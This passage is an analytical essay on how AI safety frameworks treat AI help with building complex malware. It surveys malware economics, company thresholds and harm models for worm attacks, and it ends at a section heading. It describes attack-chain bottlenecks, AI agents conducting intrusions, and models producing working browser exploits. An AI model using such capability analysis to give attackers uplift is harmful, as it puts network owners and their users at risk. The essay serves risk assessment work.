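# AI Help with Complex Malware as a Sign of Dangerous Cyber Capability

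## Complex malware and AI help in building it

Malware, short for "malicious software", is software written to damage, spy on or take over a computer without its owner's consent. The several definitions in the glossary of NIST, the US government's standards institute, depend more on purpose and permission than on technique. For example, encryption code that protects a laptop from thieves becomes part of an attack when a stranger runs it on that laptop and keeps the key.

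Specialists classify malware mostly by its purpose. Ransomware encrypts the victim's files so that the attacker can demand payment for unlocking them. Spyware secretly gathers information about a person or an organisation. A wiper erases or corrupts files so that the owner cannot recover them. A worm is defined by how it spreads, copying itself from one computer to the next so that the attacker does not have to break into each one. These labels overlap. A malicious program's payload is the part that does the intended harm, and a worm can carry ransomware or a wiper as its payload, or have no harmful payload at all.

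### Malware, exploits and intrusions

An exploit is code that takes advantage of a flaw in software. A flaw that the software's maker does not yet know about is called a zero-day, and no update exists to fix it. Malware may use an exploit, but much of it relies on other means, such as a victim opening a malicious attachment. Writing an exploit also takes different skills from building the rest of the malware. *Assessing the Risk of AI-Enabled Computer Worms* (Halstead and Righetti, 2026), a study for the research organisation GovAI, treats finding a flaw, writing the exploit for it and building the rest of a worm as separate jobs.

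An intrusion is the whole operation in which attackers use these tools. Attackers choose and study a target, get in, gain wider permissions, move between machines, and finally steal, extort or destroy. These stages form an attack chain. Malware does part of the work at some stages, but people (or, lately, AI agents) still have to decide where to go next and what to do when something fails.

NotPetya, the standard example of how much damage malware can do, had all of these parts. The attackers got in on 27 June 2017 through an update to M.E.Doc, an accounting program that most Ukrainian firms used. NotPetya then spread inside each network using, among other means, EternalBlue, an exploit that the US National Security Agency (NSA) had written and that a group calling itself the Shadow Brokers had leaked in April. The malware itself was a worm with a wiper as its payload and a false ransom note.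 The US and British governments attributed the attack to the Russian military.

The White House called NotPetya "the most destructive and costly cyber-attack in history", according to Axios' *White House confirms NotPetya malware was Russian military operation* (2018), and the shipping company Maersk alone lost $300 million. The total is usually put at $10 billion, but the evidence for that figure is limited. Halstead and Righetti found only one academic study that explained its method, by Crosignani and colleagues, which counted $1.8 billion in direct losses at eight firms outside Ukraine and another $7.3 billion in lost revenue at companies that depended on them. Some of that revenue probably went to competitors, which would make the total too high. But the study also left out Ukrainian victims, who had about three-quarters of the infections, which would make the total too low. A cruder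 calculation based on a Ukrainian minister's estimate gave $2.6 billion. Halstead and Righetti give more weight to the academic study and estimate about $10 billion, with a plausible range of $3 billion to $10 billion.

### What has made some malware hard to build

"Complex malware" here means malware that has normally needed skilled developers to build. This is only a working definition, because the safety frameworks that use the phrase give no way to measure complexity. Some figures do exist on how much work malware takes.

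Calleja, Tapiador and Caballero (2018), in *The MalSource Dataset*, collected the source code of 456 malicious programs written between 1975 and 2016 and estimated the labour behind each with COCOMO, a standard costing model for ordinary software. The model starts from the length of the program:

$$E = aL^{b}, \qquad T = 2.5\,E^{0.38}, \qquad P = E/T$$

$L$ is the number of lines in thousands, $E$ the effort in person-months, $T$ the time in months and $P$ the number of full-time developers. The constants $a$ and $b$ depend on the type of project. For Zeus, a 2007 program for controlling hijacked computers with 61,752 lines of code, the model estimates roughly 180 person-months of effort, or about 18 months for a team of ten. Across the collection, estimated effort doubled about every six and a half years. By these estimates, early malware took one person a month or two, while some programs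 from the end of the period took a team six to eight months.

These are inferences from line counts, and nobody observed the developers. Calleja and colleagues regard their figures as a lower bound because they chose the settings that give the model's lowest cost estimates. But they also found a lot of copied code, in stretches of up to several thousand lines, and the model counts copied lines as if they were newly written. I would not rely on any single figure.

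*MASCOT* (Li, Zhong and colleagues, 2025) gathered a larger and newer collection of 6,032 Windows malware specimens from the code-sharing site GitHub. The average program had 5,721 lines, and the same costing model put it at 17.5 person-months of effort, 3.6 months of development and a team of 1.1 people. These averages don't describe one typical project (17.5 divided by 3.6 is nearly five people), as happens when a few very large programs pull up the average effort. Most of the collection is small work for one developer. The collection is also limited to code that someone was willing to publish, and capable criminal groups and intelligence services have strong reasons to keep theirs private.

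Length is a poor guide to difficulty. The programs in the newer collection are slightly shorter on average than those in the older one, but their functions contain more branching logic (3.7 independent paths per function, compared with 2.1). Li and colleagues attribute this to developers now using ready-made packages for work they once coded in full. The two teams also gathered their samples differently, which may explain part of the change.

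Ordinary and complex malware differ most clearly in reliability. Malware has to work on machines that its developers do not control and may never have seen, and a crash can give the attack away. Much malware is sloppily written. An automated checker flagged one common programming error, the use of a pointer that leads nowhere, in 31% of the 2,259 C and C++ specimens that Li and colleagues had. Researchers at the security company Symantec spent weeks taking apart Stuxnet, a worm that sabotaged an industrial control system, and described it as mostly bug-free, which they called rare for malware. Symantec's *W32.Stuxnet Dossier* (2010) estimated that a core team of five to ten people worked on it for six months, or 30 to 60 person-months, not counting management, quality assurance and the people who set up test systems to mirror the target.

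Some of the skill behind Stuxnet had little to do with hacking. Langner, a consultancy on the security of industrial equipment, inferred from the code that its developers had backgrounds in engineering and materials science. They could not run an acceptance test at the real site, so they had to rely on their knowledge of the machinery to get it right.

State backing does not guarantee that sort of quality. WannaCry, a ransomware worm that North Korean hackers released in May 2017, contained numerous errors, including an accidental off switch that let a researcher halt the damage after seven hours. Specialists judged NotPetya, released six weeks later, to be sophisticated and well tested, but it escaped its creators' control and hit companies far outside Ukraine. *The Subversive Trilemma* (Maschmeyer, 2021) argues that this pattern is general because speed, intensity and control work against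 each other in cyber operations, so attackers who want more of one usually give up some of another. Attackers who spend less time on studying the target and on development tend to achieve a weaker effect or cause damage in the wrong place.

How much of the difficulty lies in the malware, and how much in the exploit? For destructive worms, Halstead and Righetti think the exploit was much the harder part. NSA analysts reportedly spent nearly a year on EternalBlue, while payloads comparable to those of WannaCry and NotPetya now sell for about $1,000. But the remaining work was not trivial. Once the exploit had leaked, anybody could have used it, and in the next two months the only people who launched hugely damaging worms with it worked for states. Unwillingness may explain some of that. Halstead and Righetti also estimated the chance that an attacker of a given kind, handed a suitable exploit,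 could complete the rest of such a worm within a year:

| Attacker | Estimated chance |
|---|---|
| Hobbyist | 0.1–2% |
| Individual professional hacker | 1–20% |
| Well-known criminal group | 5–60% |
| State with strong cyber forces, such as North Korea | about 100% |

The first three rows draw on a pilot survey of about 20 respondents, and the wide ranges show how little anyone knows about the middle of the scale. Still, the steep rise from top to bottom fairly illustrates what "normally needed skilled developers" means.

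### Three things that people call "AI malware"

The phrase covers at least three different things, and some writers use it more broadly still. *The State of AI-Enabled Malware August 2026* (2026), by Unit 42, the research arm of the security company Palo Alto Networks, includes programs that merely use an AI company's brand to lure victims.

This section covers malware that a person builds with AI help. The developer asks a model to write, correct or improve code. The finished program may contain no AI and can look exactly like one a human wrote alone.

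Other malware calls an AI model while it is running. In November 2025 Google reported the first malware families it had seen doing this. They used a language model to generate scripts and disguise their own code. SentinelLABS's *LLM-Enabled Malware In the Wild* explains that defenders' scanners have less to find before the program runs, because some of the malicious code does not exist until then.

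In another category, AI agents carry out the intrusion, choosing and performing steps along the attack chain. In November 2026 Unit 42 described attackers using autonomous AI against semiconductor, defence and civil-society targets. Such an agent may write new malware during the attack or rely on existing tools. The categories can overlap, as in a worm built by the research group CleverHans, in which AI agents work out a separate attack for each machine they reach.

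The difference between malware that calls a language model and malware built with a model's help matters to anyone judging a model. A program that calls a model may be crude and have taken only an afternoon to write, so its existence is weak evidence of how far AI helps a developer build something difficult. Polished spyware may have been built with a great deal of help from a model and contain no trace of it.

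### Uplift, thresholds and indicators

A safety framework is an AI developer's published policy on which model capabilities trigger further testing or protective measures. Most frameworks use capability thresholds, which are levels of ability that require stronger safeguards against misuse once a model reaches them. For example, developers can train a model to refuse certain requests, automatically filter its inputs and outputs, monitor accounts for suspicious patterns, or limit the most capable version to vetted users.

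Many thresholds depend on uplift, which is what a person can do with the model beyond what they could do with other available tools. A tester who looks only at the output can easily confuse uplift with harmfulness. If a model writes a basic ransomware payload for someone who could have bought an equivalent for $1,000, the output is harmful but the uplift is small. If it enables a lone hobbyist to produce something as reliable as NotPetya, the uplift is very large.

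Developers cannot directly observe whether a model could enable a severe attack, so they look for indicators, which are narrower abilities that count as evidence of it. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and OpenAI, lists help with developing complex malware among five "strong indicators". The others are help with planning attacks, discovering new zero-day exploits, gaining wider permissions inside a system, and autonomous attacks on well-defended targets. The Forum's *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026) advises developers to test whether a model does these things significantly better than other available resources, and to interpret the results together.

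Almost every ability on that list is dual use, meaning it is useful to both defenders and attackers. A model that can find a flaw in software can help the software's owner fix it, and people who understand how malware works write the tools that detect it. Evidence that a model has one of these abilities therefore doesn't show who will use it or for what.

Suppose testers give a model to people with little programming experience, and most of them build reliable ransomware within a week, while a similar group with search engines and public code fails. Both the indicator and the uplift are present. But suppose the threshold is whether such people could carry out a sophisticated attack on a hospital. They would still have to get into the hospital's network, gain control of its important machines and reach the backups, and the model may not help with any of that. After the ransomware result, the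 testers should examine those other stages much more closely, but the result doesn't establish whether the model helps with them. A different model might cross the threshold without writing any complex malware, by guiding an intruder through the entire attack using malware that is already for sale.

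## Setting out what the threshold claims

Before testing whether a model helps with complex malware, an assessor has to know what consequences a positive result would have. Under one company's framework, it could put the model in a category that requires stronger safeguards, while under another it would only be a reason to investigate further. Several frameworks don't mention malware at all. Companies also revise these documents often, so an assessor can easily test against a clause that has since been removed.

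### Anthropic's clause and its removal

The phrase "developing complex malware" appears in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025), which took effect on 14 May 2025. Under the heading "Cyber Operations", Anthropic described a model that could "significantly enhance or automate sophisticated destructive cyber attacks". It gave three examples: finding new chains of zero-day exploits, developing complex malware, and running large network intrusions that are hard to detect. The list was open-ended, so a model could have the capability without writing any malware.

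Anthropic had already marked cyber operations for investigation in its October 2024 rewrite of the policy, as *Anthropic rewrote its RSP* noted. Version 2.2 changed only a footnote about which insiders the company's security had to guard against.

In the clause on cyber operations, Anthropic promised only "ongoing assessment" and set no capability threshold. It would consult experts, test models before or after release, consider tiered access or phased releases, and document notable results. Anthropic did have thresholds for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. If testers could not show that a model was far enough below one of these thresholds, the company would treat the model as having crossed it and apply a stronger package of safeguards, ASL-3. It had no such rule for cyber operations, so an inconclusive malware test had no automatic consequence.

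Anthropic gave two reasons for holding back. It did not yet know where the threshold should be or which safeguards should go with it. It also thought that by the time models had these abilities, there might be evidence that stricter safeguards were unnecessary, for example because defenders could use similar abilities. By contrast, if models could help people with basic technical training make weapons, Anthropic saw "no clear reason to expect an offsetting improvement in defensive capabilities". An assessor working under version 2.2 therefore had to consider how much both attackers and defenders gained, but the policy gave no method for weighing the two.

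Nine months later, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026), which took effect on 24 February 2026, no longer included the clause. Of its four thresholds, two concern chemical and biological weapons, one concerns AI systems with opportunities for serious sabotage, and one concerns automated research. Anthropic revised the policy four more times between April and July without adding a cyber threshold. The last of these, *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), was still current on Anthropic's website on 2 December 2026.

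There are two possible explanations for why Anthropic dropped cyber, both of them guesses. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, wondered whether it was because Anthropic's models would now pass every test. The other possible reason is the policy's scope. Version 3.0 reserves "catastrophic risk" for the most severe harms, such as threats to human existence or the destabilisation of global systems, and an attack on the scale of NotPetya would probably fall short of that.

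Anthropic still assesses cyber risk under a separate compliance framework, which it published in December 2025 to meet SB 53, California's transparency law for developers of the most advanced models. Anthropic says this framework sorts model capabilities into tiers for several risks, including cyber offence. Its voluntary scaling policy could still cover cyber harm at the automated-research threshold, which applies only once AI can replace or greatly speed up large teams of top researchers. At that point, Anthropic recommends that developers make a strong argument that no user will become significantly more likely to cause catastrophic harm, by whatever means. The scaling policy's clause on "complex malware" was never a threshold, and Anthropic has since withdrawn it.

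### Microsoft's "High" level

Microsoft also names complex malware, and in its framework the phrase belongs to an actual threshold. The Frontier Model Forum reproduced the text as it stood in January 2026. Microsoft has four levels:

- At Low, a model can gather public information about security threats but cannot meaningfully plan or carry out an attack.
- At Medium, it helps low-skilled people with simple deception such as phishing, by partly automating tasks like choosing targets.
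- At High, it gives "meaningful uplift" to a "low-to-medium skilled actor" in creating and conducting highly disruptive or destructive attacks, including on critical infrastructure.
- At Critical, it gives low-skilled people meaningful help in finding and exploiting major vulnerabilities, or lets well-resourced experts carry out new and effective strategies against hardened (well-defended) targets.

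Complex malware comes in at High, as an example of how a model might provide the uplift. New zero-day exploit chains are another.

Microsoft's wording is more definite than Anthropic's was, because it specifies both the kind of attacker and the kind of harm. On the most natural reading, malware help counts when it makes a destructive attack more feasible for that attacker. A hurried assessor could still treat the example as sufficient and rate a model High just because it wrote sophisticated malware.

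There is also a gap between Medium and High. A model that helps a novice write ordinary, working ransomware goes beyond Medium, which covers planning but expressly excludes execution, yet it may not enable the highly disruptive attacks that High requires. If it doesn't, the assessor has to choose one of the two levels even though neither fits.

### Thresholds that do not mention malware

METR, a non-profit that studies dangerous AI capabilities, lists twelve companies' published frameworks in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*. The Forum's comparison covers six of those companies. In January 2026, the thresholds of the four companies in this table did not mention malware, though help with malware could still be relevant to some of them.

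| Framework | Threshold in January 2026 | How malware help could count |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, Preparedness Framework | **High:** the model removes bottlenecks to scaling cyber operations, for instance by automating whole operations against reasonably hardened targets, or by automating the discovery and exploitation of useful vulnerabilities. **Critical:** with no human intervention, it develops working zero-day exploits for many hardened critical systems, or it devises and carries out new attack strategies from a high-level goal | At High, if writing malware is one of the bottlenecks |
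| Google DeepMind, Frontier Safety Framework | **Cyber uplift level 1:** enough uplift in high-impact attacks to cause additional expected harm at severe scale | If it adds enough to the expected harm |
| Meta, Frontier AI Framework | Any of three outcomes: automated compromise of a well-protected corporate-scale network; automated discovery and reliable exploitation of critical zero-days in popular software before defenders can patch them; widespread economic damage through fraud and scams at scale | Only as part of one of these outcomes |
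| Amazon, Frontier Model Safety Framework | "Material uplift", beyond other public research or tools, that lets a moderately skilled person find valuable new vulnerabilities and automate their exploitation | Very little, because the threshold concerns vulnerabilities and exploits |

A model that writes excellent malware but cannot find new flaws in software might reach Microsoft's High level. It would not reach Amazon's threshold, and it would reach one of Meta's only if it could also complete an automated attack. To apply Google DeepMind's threshold, someone would have to estimate how much expected harm the malware adds, which requires probabilities for the other stages of an attack.

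OpenAI's High level is the hardest of the four to apply here, because whether malware is a bottleneck depends on the attacker. By Halstead and Righetti's estimates, the work that remains after an attacker has a suitable exploit is clearly a bottleneck for a hobbyist but no obstacle to a capable state. OpenAI's wording does not specify which kind of attacker the assessor should consider.

Anthropic issued five versions of its policy between February and July 2026, so the January wording of any company's framework may be out of date.

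### The European definition

Developers can sign the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI to show that they comply with the AI Act. Signatories must always assess four risks, one of which is cyber offence. METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025), a template for companies, takes its definition of cyber offence from the code. The risk is that a model enables "large-scale sophisticated cyber-attacks", including on critical systems and infrastructure. A model can add to that risk by "significantly lowering the barriers to entry" for malicious people, or by significantly increasing the potential impact of offensive operations.

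That last part widens the question, because company thresholds mostly concern what models do for people with little skill. Suppose a model saves an established ransomware group months of development and helps it attack many more victims. This case fits the European definition, but it fits Microsoft's High level poorly because the group's members are not "low-to-medium skilled".

The code leaves developers to define their own risk tiers. METR gives an example of a tier without recommending it. A model reaches this tier when it can autonomously carry out damaging attacks at or below the cost of hiring human experts. METR measures this as a 50% success rate on offensive security challenges that would take a median expert eight hours.

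Two assessors with the same challenges should get similar answers, which is an advantage over the word "significantly". But the measurement covers only part of the risk. It involves no human user, so it cannot be used to measure how much a novice gains, and METR notes that developers may want further tiers for uplift. Depending on the challenges, a model could also pass without writing any malware.

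### The Forum's two thresholds and five indicators

In its report of 13 February 2026, the Frontier Model Forum identified two core thresholds that its members' frameworks had in common. One is whether a model can significantly enable people with limited security expertise to conduct sophisticated attacks. The other is whether an AI system can carry out an entire attack without human intervention. The report's table of members' thresholds includes Anthropic's Cyber Operations clause, although Anthropic had expressly declined to call the clause a threshold and withdrew it eleven days after the report.

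Complex malware is one of the Forum's five strong indicators, which serve as evidence for both thresholds rather than as part of their definitions. The Forum does not rank the five, and it admits that nobody yet knows which combination of evidence is enough.

The malware indicator covers a model that will "assist with or autonomously" develop complex malware. A novice building something difficult with a model's help bears mainly on the first threshold, while an agent building it alone bears more on the second, although the agent would still have to get through the rest of the attack chain. A test report that records only "the model can develop complex malware" omits whether the model assisted someone or worked alone, which the assessor needs to know.

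The Forum's wording also varies within the same report. In one place the first threshold concerns "sophisticated cyberattacks". A few lines later, a model crosses a critical threshold if it meaningfully reduces the expertise, resources or time that low-skilled people need for "malicious cyber operations". That standard is much lower, and a model might meet it merely by helping a novice write a crude password stealer more quickly. The second threshold also changes, from fully automating an attack to automating "portions or the entirety" of one.

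The documents also rank some abilities differently. Microsoft ranks gathering public information about security threats as Low, while the Forum, which Microsoft belongs to, lists it as an example of attack planning, one of its strong indicators. The two rankings are compatible only because the Forum asks whether the model does the task *significantly better* than other available resources, and nobody has defined that phrase.

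### How two assessors can disagree

Suppose a trial finds that a model lets a competent programmer with no security background build ransomware in two weeks, and that the ransomware runs reliably on many kinds of machine. A similar programmer using a search engine and public code needs three months. Nobody in the trial tried to get the ransomware into a defended network. Has the model reached Microsoft's High level?

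One assessor says the case meets the threshold. Reliable ransomware of this kind used to take skilled developers, so it is complex. The programmer is within the "low-to-medium" range, and cutting the work from three months to two weeks is a meaningful gain. Microsoft also gives developing complex malware as an example.

Another assessor says the trial does not meet the threshold. Comparable payloads are already sold cheaply, so the programmer could have bought one. The trial also has not shown that the programmer could conduct a highly disruptive attack, because the program has not got into anyone's network.

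The two disagree about four things that the clause leaves open, so neither has misread it, and repeating the trial with more participants would not resolve their disagreement.

**What "complex" means.** Reliability on unfamiliar machines is a better sign of skill than the amount of code, though it is harder to score. The working definition used here, a program that normally needs skilled developers, also has a weakness. If AI tools let most programmers build a certain kind of program, then after a year or two it would no longer "normally" need skilled developers, and the ability to build it would stop counting as dangerous because it had spread.

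The Forum acknowledges that developers have to use their own judgement about what counts as "significant", "meaningful" or "material" uplift, and that this makes it hard to compare companies. There is also no settled unit for measuring uplift. A model might halve the time a task takes, double the share of people who succeed, or let a few people do something that none could do before. The last seems the most worrying, but an average over all participants could hide it.

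Frameworks differ in whether and how they specify the attacker. Amazon's example is someone with an undergraduate-level understanding of offensive security, and Microsoft's range starts at a lower skill level. Anthropic's old clause did not specify an attacker. As the Forum points out, frameworks generally leave out highly skilled and well-resourced groups, which may be able to do the most harm. The Forum also leaves open whether to count a small gain for a great many novices or a large gain for a single attacker. A model could provide only the small gain for many novices, and the total damage might still be severe.

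Amazon compares the model with other publicly available research and tools, but it is unclear whether these include malware sold on criminal markets or rival companies' AI models. If rival models are included, each new model may be only slightly better than the last one another company released, so no model would ever provide significant uplift, even as novices become more capable every few months. If they are excluded, a company may restrict its model while attackers use a competitor's.

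Anthropic's current policy commits the company to acknowledging when a model poses significant risk in absolute terms, even if the model adds little to the risk from other companies' models. When the comparison with other models plays a major part in a decision to go ahead, the board and a separate oversight trust must approve the risk report. Someone assessing a model's help with malware could likewise report two results, one comparing it with everything available now and one comparing it with what was available at a fixed point in the past.

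Anthropic has fixed such a point for another risk. The test in Version 3.4 is whether a model can replace scarce experts in the development of new chemical and biological weapons, and footnotes give examples of what the vague terms mean. A "well-resourced team" might have millions of dollars and support from people with recent doctorates from top programmes. The "small number" of specialists who could otherwise do the work might be in the hundreds. The baseline is a world with only the best AI models of 2023. These figures are rough, but they make it much less likely that people will disagree only because they read the terms differently.

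No published clause sets out a testable claim for complex malware, so assessors have to write one themselves before they see any results. A usable claim might be that programmers with a degree and no security experience can, within a month, use the model to produce malware that works on at least nine out of ten unfamiliar test machines, and that a similar group with public code and the best models of 2023 almost never can. The numbers are debatable, but a second assessor could test this claim and find it false, whereas "significantly enhance" is too vague to test. Assessors should also record whether the claim is an indicator or the threshold itself. This one is only an indicator, because it does not cover how the malware would reach a victim.

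### The case for leaving room for judgement

A threshold can be precise and still be set at the wrong level. Anthropic's first policy, in 2023, treated a model's ability to copy itself and adapt without human help as a trigger for stronger safeguards. A year later, the company decided that the level it had chosen did not justify those safeguards, and it turned the trigger into a checkpoint for further testing. Anthropic said it had wanted some threshold in place while it worked out what the threats were.

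Rigid procedures also caused problems. The first policy required a round of tests every three months, and Anthropic reported missing one deadline by three days while its teams improved their methods. It then extended the interval to six months because it had found that testing every three months put frequency ahead of quality.

People can interpret a threshold differently even when it includes a number. Version 3.0 set the automated-research threshold at the point where a model could compress two years of 2018–2024 AI progress into one. Within six weeks, readers had noticed that this could mean doubling either the rate at which AI capabilities improve or the productivity of researchers. Anthropic clarified the wording in April 2026 and revised the threshold again in July, adding that it "has proven difficult to operationalize".

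Flexibility also makes sense in cyber because a fixed list of dangerous malware types would soon be out of date. Defenders patch old flaws while researchers and attackers find new ones, and the Forum expects some capabilities that look advanced today to become routine defensive practice.

The main objection to flexible wording is that it leaves the developer to judge its own case. Anthropic's newer policy asks developers for a "strong argument" that they have contained a risk. Mowshowitz replies that a company can always persuade itself when enough is at stake. Anthropic partly agrees, writing that developers may have very different views of good risk assessment, and that the best long-term answer is probably for third parties to decide which arguments are adequate. Mowshowitz sees a danger in outside control too, since a government with a veto over model releases could use it as leverage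 for other purposes.

These are good reasons to let assessors change their tests and weigh conflicting results, but much weaker reasons not to specify which attacker a clause is about or what the model has to outperform. A company can specify both in a footnote, as Anthropic did for biological and chemical weapons, and still leave the rest to expert judgement.

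## Tracing the path from malware help to severe harm

The harm from a model that helps with malware depends on what stops attackers now. The model changes little for attackers who already have good enough malware but can't get into defended networks, but it could change a great deal for those who can get in and have nothing reliable to run there.

Assessors therefore need a model of harm before they choose tests. It should describe who would attack, which stages they must complete, how likely they are to complete each one, and how bad the result would be. Without it, assessors may spend months measuring an ability that attackers already have.

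### An invented example

Take an attack that does severe harm only if the malware works, reaches its target and then does severe damage there. The chances here are invented: 0.2 that the malware works, 0.05 that it reaches the target and 0.5 that it does severe damage once it arrives. If the three are independent, the chance that an attempt does severe harm is

$$0.2 \times 0.05 \times 0.5 = 0.005$$

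so 100 attempts would produce 0.5 severe events on average. Now suppose a new AI model raises the chance that the malware works to 0.8 and changes nothing else. The chance per attempt becomes 0.02, and 100 attempts produce 2 severe events on average. The chance of at least one severe event in those 100 attempts rises from 39% to 87%. An assessor who dismissed the malware result because the program still has to reach its target would overlook a fourfold increase in expected harm.

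But even perfect malware would produce only 2.5 events, because 95% of attempts would still fail to reach the target. In general, perfecting a stage that succeeds with probability $p$ multiplies the total by $1/p$. At the start, perfect malware would multiply the harm by 5, and perfect access to the target would multiply it by 20. Once the new model is out, perfecting the malware would multiply the harm by only 1.25, while perfecting access would still multiply it by 20. More malware tests would then be of little use to the company, so its testers should find out whether the model also helps attackers reach their targets.

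The limit of 2.5 applies to 100 attempts. If 1,000 people try because malware is easier to make, the same chance of 0.02 produces 20 events on average. A test of the model can't measure how many people would try, so the assessor has to estimate that number separately.

### GovAI's model of worm attacks

Halstead and Righetti built a model of this kind for worms that wipe, encrypt or corrupt data on a large number of machines. They divide attackers into five classes by the resources each could put into a single operation. A hobbyist has a few days and up to $1,000, and an individual professional hacker has several weeks and $10,000. A well-known criminal group has about ten experienced people, several months and $1 million. States such as North Korea and Iran can use 100 specialists for a year, and the most capable states can use 1,000 for several years. The people they surveyed estimated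 that there are about a million hobbyists and about five states in the top class.

For each class $i$, Halstead and Righetti estimate a capability $c_i$, the chance that its members could launch such a worm within a year, and a willingness $w_i$, the chance that at least one of them would do so if able. The chance of at least one attack in a year is then

$$P = 1 - \prod_i (1 - c_i w_i)$$

and multiplying $P$ by the likely damage gives the expected harm from the first major attack. For the damage they use a range that runs up to about $150 billion, based partly on scenarios from the insurer Lloyd's.

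Halstead and Righetti's willingness estimates are 99% for hobbyists, 85% for individual professionals and only 3% or 4% for each of the other classes. Before 2005, when security was weaker, lone hackers released worms fairly often, and one of these, ILOVEYOU, infected about 50 million machines. Organised criminals have more to lose. The gang behind the Conficker worm of 2008 infected about 10 million machines, attracted the attention of the whole security industry, and never used the worm for a major attack. Respondents to Halstead and Righetti's survey gave much higher estimates for criminal groups than the pair's own 4%. The median expert said 60%, and the median superforecaster (someone with a strong record in forecasting tournaments) said 90%.

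Capability has two parts. The attacker needs what Halstead and Righetti call an elite exploit, which works without any action by the victim, gives the attacker high-level permissions and affects software on more than ten million machines. The attacker also has to build the rest of the worm, which is roughly the part that AI help with complex malware would make easier. Halstead and Righetti asked what would happen if AI helped with exploits and did not estimate the effect of help with the rest of the worm, but their median estimates allow a rough calculation. The first two columns of figures below are theirs, and the other three come from multiplying them.

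| Attacker | Can write the exploit | Can build the rest | Can do both now | With perfect malware help | With a ready-made exploit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hobbyist | about 0% | 1% | about 0% | about 0% | 1% |
| Individual professional | 0.1% | 8% | 0.008% | 0.1% | 8% |
| Criminal group | 6% | 33% | 2% | 6% | 33% |
| State such as North Korea | 33% | 100% | 33% | 33% | 100% |
| Most capable states | 95% | 100% | 95% | 95% | 100% |

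Perfect malware help triples a criminal group's chance of success but does nothing for states, which can already build the rest of a worm. With the willingness estimates included, it raises the yearly chance of an attack from 4.2% to 4.4%. Giving everyone an exploit but no other help raises that chance to about 15%. With both kinds of help, an attack becomes almost certain, because the calculation then assumes that a million hobbyists could all launch one. That last result isn't a realistic forecast, since it leaves out any response by defenders. But it shows that malware help, which adds almost nothing by itself, could matter a great deal to people who already have an exploit.

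These figures are rough. They rest on the judgement of two researchers and a small survey, in which only four security experts answered the capability questions in the second round. The starting figure of 4.2% is also well below the historical rate of about 13% a year, which is based on two worms since 2009 that caused at least $1 billion in damage.

In Halstead and Righetti's own scenario, an AI model that anyone can download and that has no safeguards lets a quarter of individual professional hackers develop elite exploits with three months of full-time work. They estimate that this would raise expected damage from the first major worm by roughly $1 billion to $10 billion a year. When they asked respondents directly for the chance of a worm causing at least $10 billion in damage in 2026, the median expert's answer rose about 3.5-fold, to 41%, and the median superforecaster's tripled, to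 15%.

Their view that the exploit is the main bottleneck gets some support from EternalRocks, a worm that appeared about a month after the Shadow Brokers leaked the NSA's tools. It used seven of those tools, compared with WannaCry's two, and some observers considered it more complex than WannaCry, though it had no destructive payload. Once the exploits were public, someone built the rest of the worm quickly. This is weak evidence about what novices can do, because nobody knows how many people made EternalRocks or how skilled they were. The labour behind WannaCry is also uncertain. Halstead and Righetti's assumptions give estimates from 3 to 25 person-months.

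Exploits have since become less of a bottleneck. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 produced working exploits for a set of flaws in the Firefox browser only twice in several hundred attempts. Claude Mythos, a model that Anthropic previewed in April 2026, did so 181 times with the same flaws. None of the exploits Anthropic reported had every feature of an elite exploit. Even so, Halstead and Righetti think their respondents' forecasts for the exploit scenario, with medians between 2029 and 2032, now look conservative. As exploits become easier to get, the rest of the worm accounts for more of the remaining difficulty, so an assessor who rightly gave malware help little weight in 2025 may have to give it much more now.

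### What an attack costs an expert

Worms are unusual in depending so heavily on one ability. Espionage and attacks on critical infrastructure need a much wider range of skills. *A Framework for Evaluating Emerging Cyberattack Capabilities of AI* (Rodriguez, Popa et al., 2025), from Google DeepMind, looks at a broader set of attacks and argues that the main danger from AI in this field is a collapse in the cost of stages that used to be expensive. It suggests tracking this the way economists track inflation, with a "basket" of typical attacks whose costs researchers remeasure as models improve.

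To fill the basket, they drew on more than 12,000 recorded attempts to use AI in cyberattacks, along with databases of past incidents. They settled on seven types of attack chain:

- phishing
- malware, including ransomware and worms
- denial of service, which floods a service with traffic
- interception of communications between two parties
- SQL injection, which abuses the way a website queries its database
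- zero-day attacks
- cross-site scripting, which plants malicious code in web pages that other people visit

Several of these can do damage without any new malware. Even for the malware type, developing the program is only one of five bottlenecks that Rodriguez and colleagues list. The others are avoiding detection, getting the program onto the target, keeping it there and communicating with it secretly.

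The 12,000 records show where attackers tried to use AI but don't show where they most needed help. To estimate costs, Rodriguez and colleagues asked ten offensive-security experts at Google what it would take to repeat 13 very damaging attacks from 2010 onwards, including Stuxnet, WannaCry and NotPetya. The experts were to assume that the attacker was a Google security specialist of median skill, working without AI. The researchers converted working days into money at $500,000 a year and called a phase a bottleneck if it made up at least 10% of the total cost.

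| Phase | Attacks in which it was a bottleneck (of 13) | Average share of cost |
|---|---|---|
| Studying the target | 7 | 19.2% |
| Weaponisation (preparing the tools) | 9 | 35.9% |
| Delivery | 4 | 8.3% |
| Exploitation | 4 | 9.8% |
| Installation | 2 | 3.2% |
| Remote control of the malware | 3 | 6.4% |
| Carrying out the final aim | 5 | 17.6% |

The seven average shares probably cover all 13 attacks, since they add up to about 100%. Rodriguez and colleagues describe each average as covering only the attacks in which that phase was a bottleneck, but that can't be right for the four phases that average less than 10%.

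Malware development appears to belong to weaponisation, the most common bottleneck and the phase with the largest average share of the cost. This need not contradict Halstead and Righetti's finding that the exploit was much harder than the rest of a worm, because weaponisation covers more than malware. Rodriguez and colleagues' examples of AI misuse in this phase include making fake company profiles. Writing an exploit may also belong there, with "exploitation" covering only its use against the target. The experts gave no separate figure for malware, so 35.9% is best read as the share for a wider group of tasks that includes it.

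The experts' cost shares also provide very little information about novices, the group that many company thresholds are about. The experts imagined a competent professional, so their estimates are informative about savings for skilled attackers. For an attack with the average shares, making weaponisation completely free would let the same budget pay for about 1.6 times as many attacks. That is a useful saving for a team that could already do the work, but a novice may be unable to produce the malware at any price they could afford.

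Rodriguez and colleagues used the bottlenecks to choose the 50 tasks in their benchmark. They were right to look at where attackers struggle before choosing tasks, but 13 attacks are a small sample, and a single case can change the averages a lot. Leaving out the 2020 SolarWinds espionage campaign cuts the average cost of carrying out the final aim from $525,000 to $16,500.

### When the stages depend on each other

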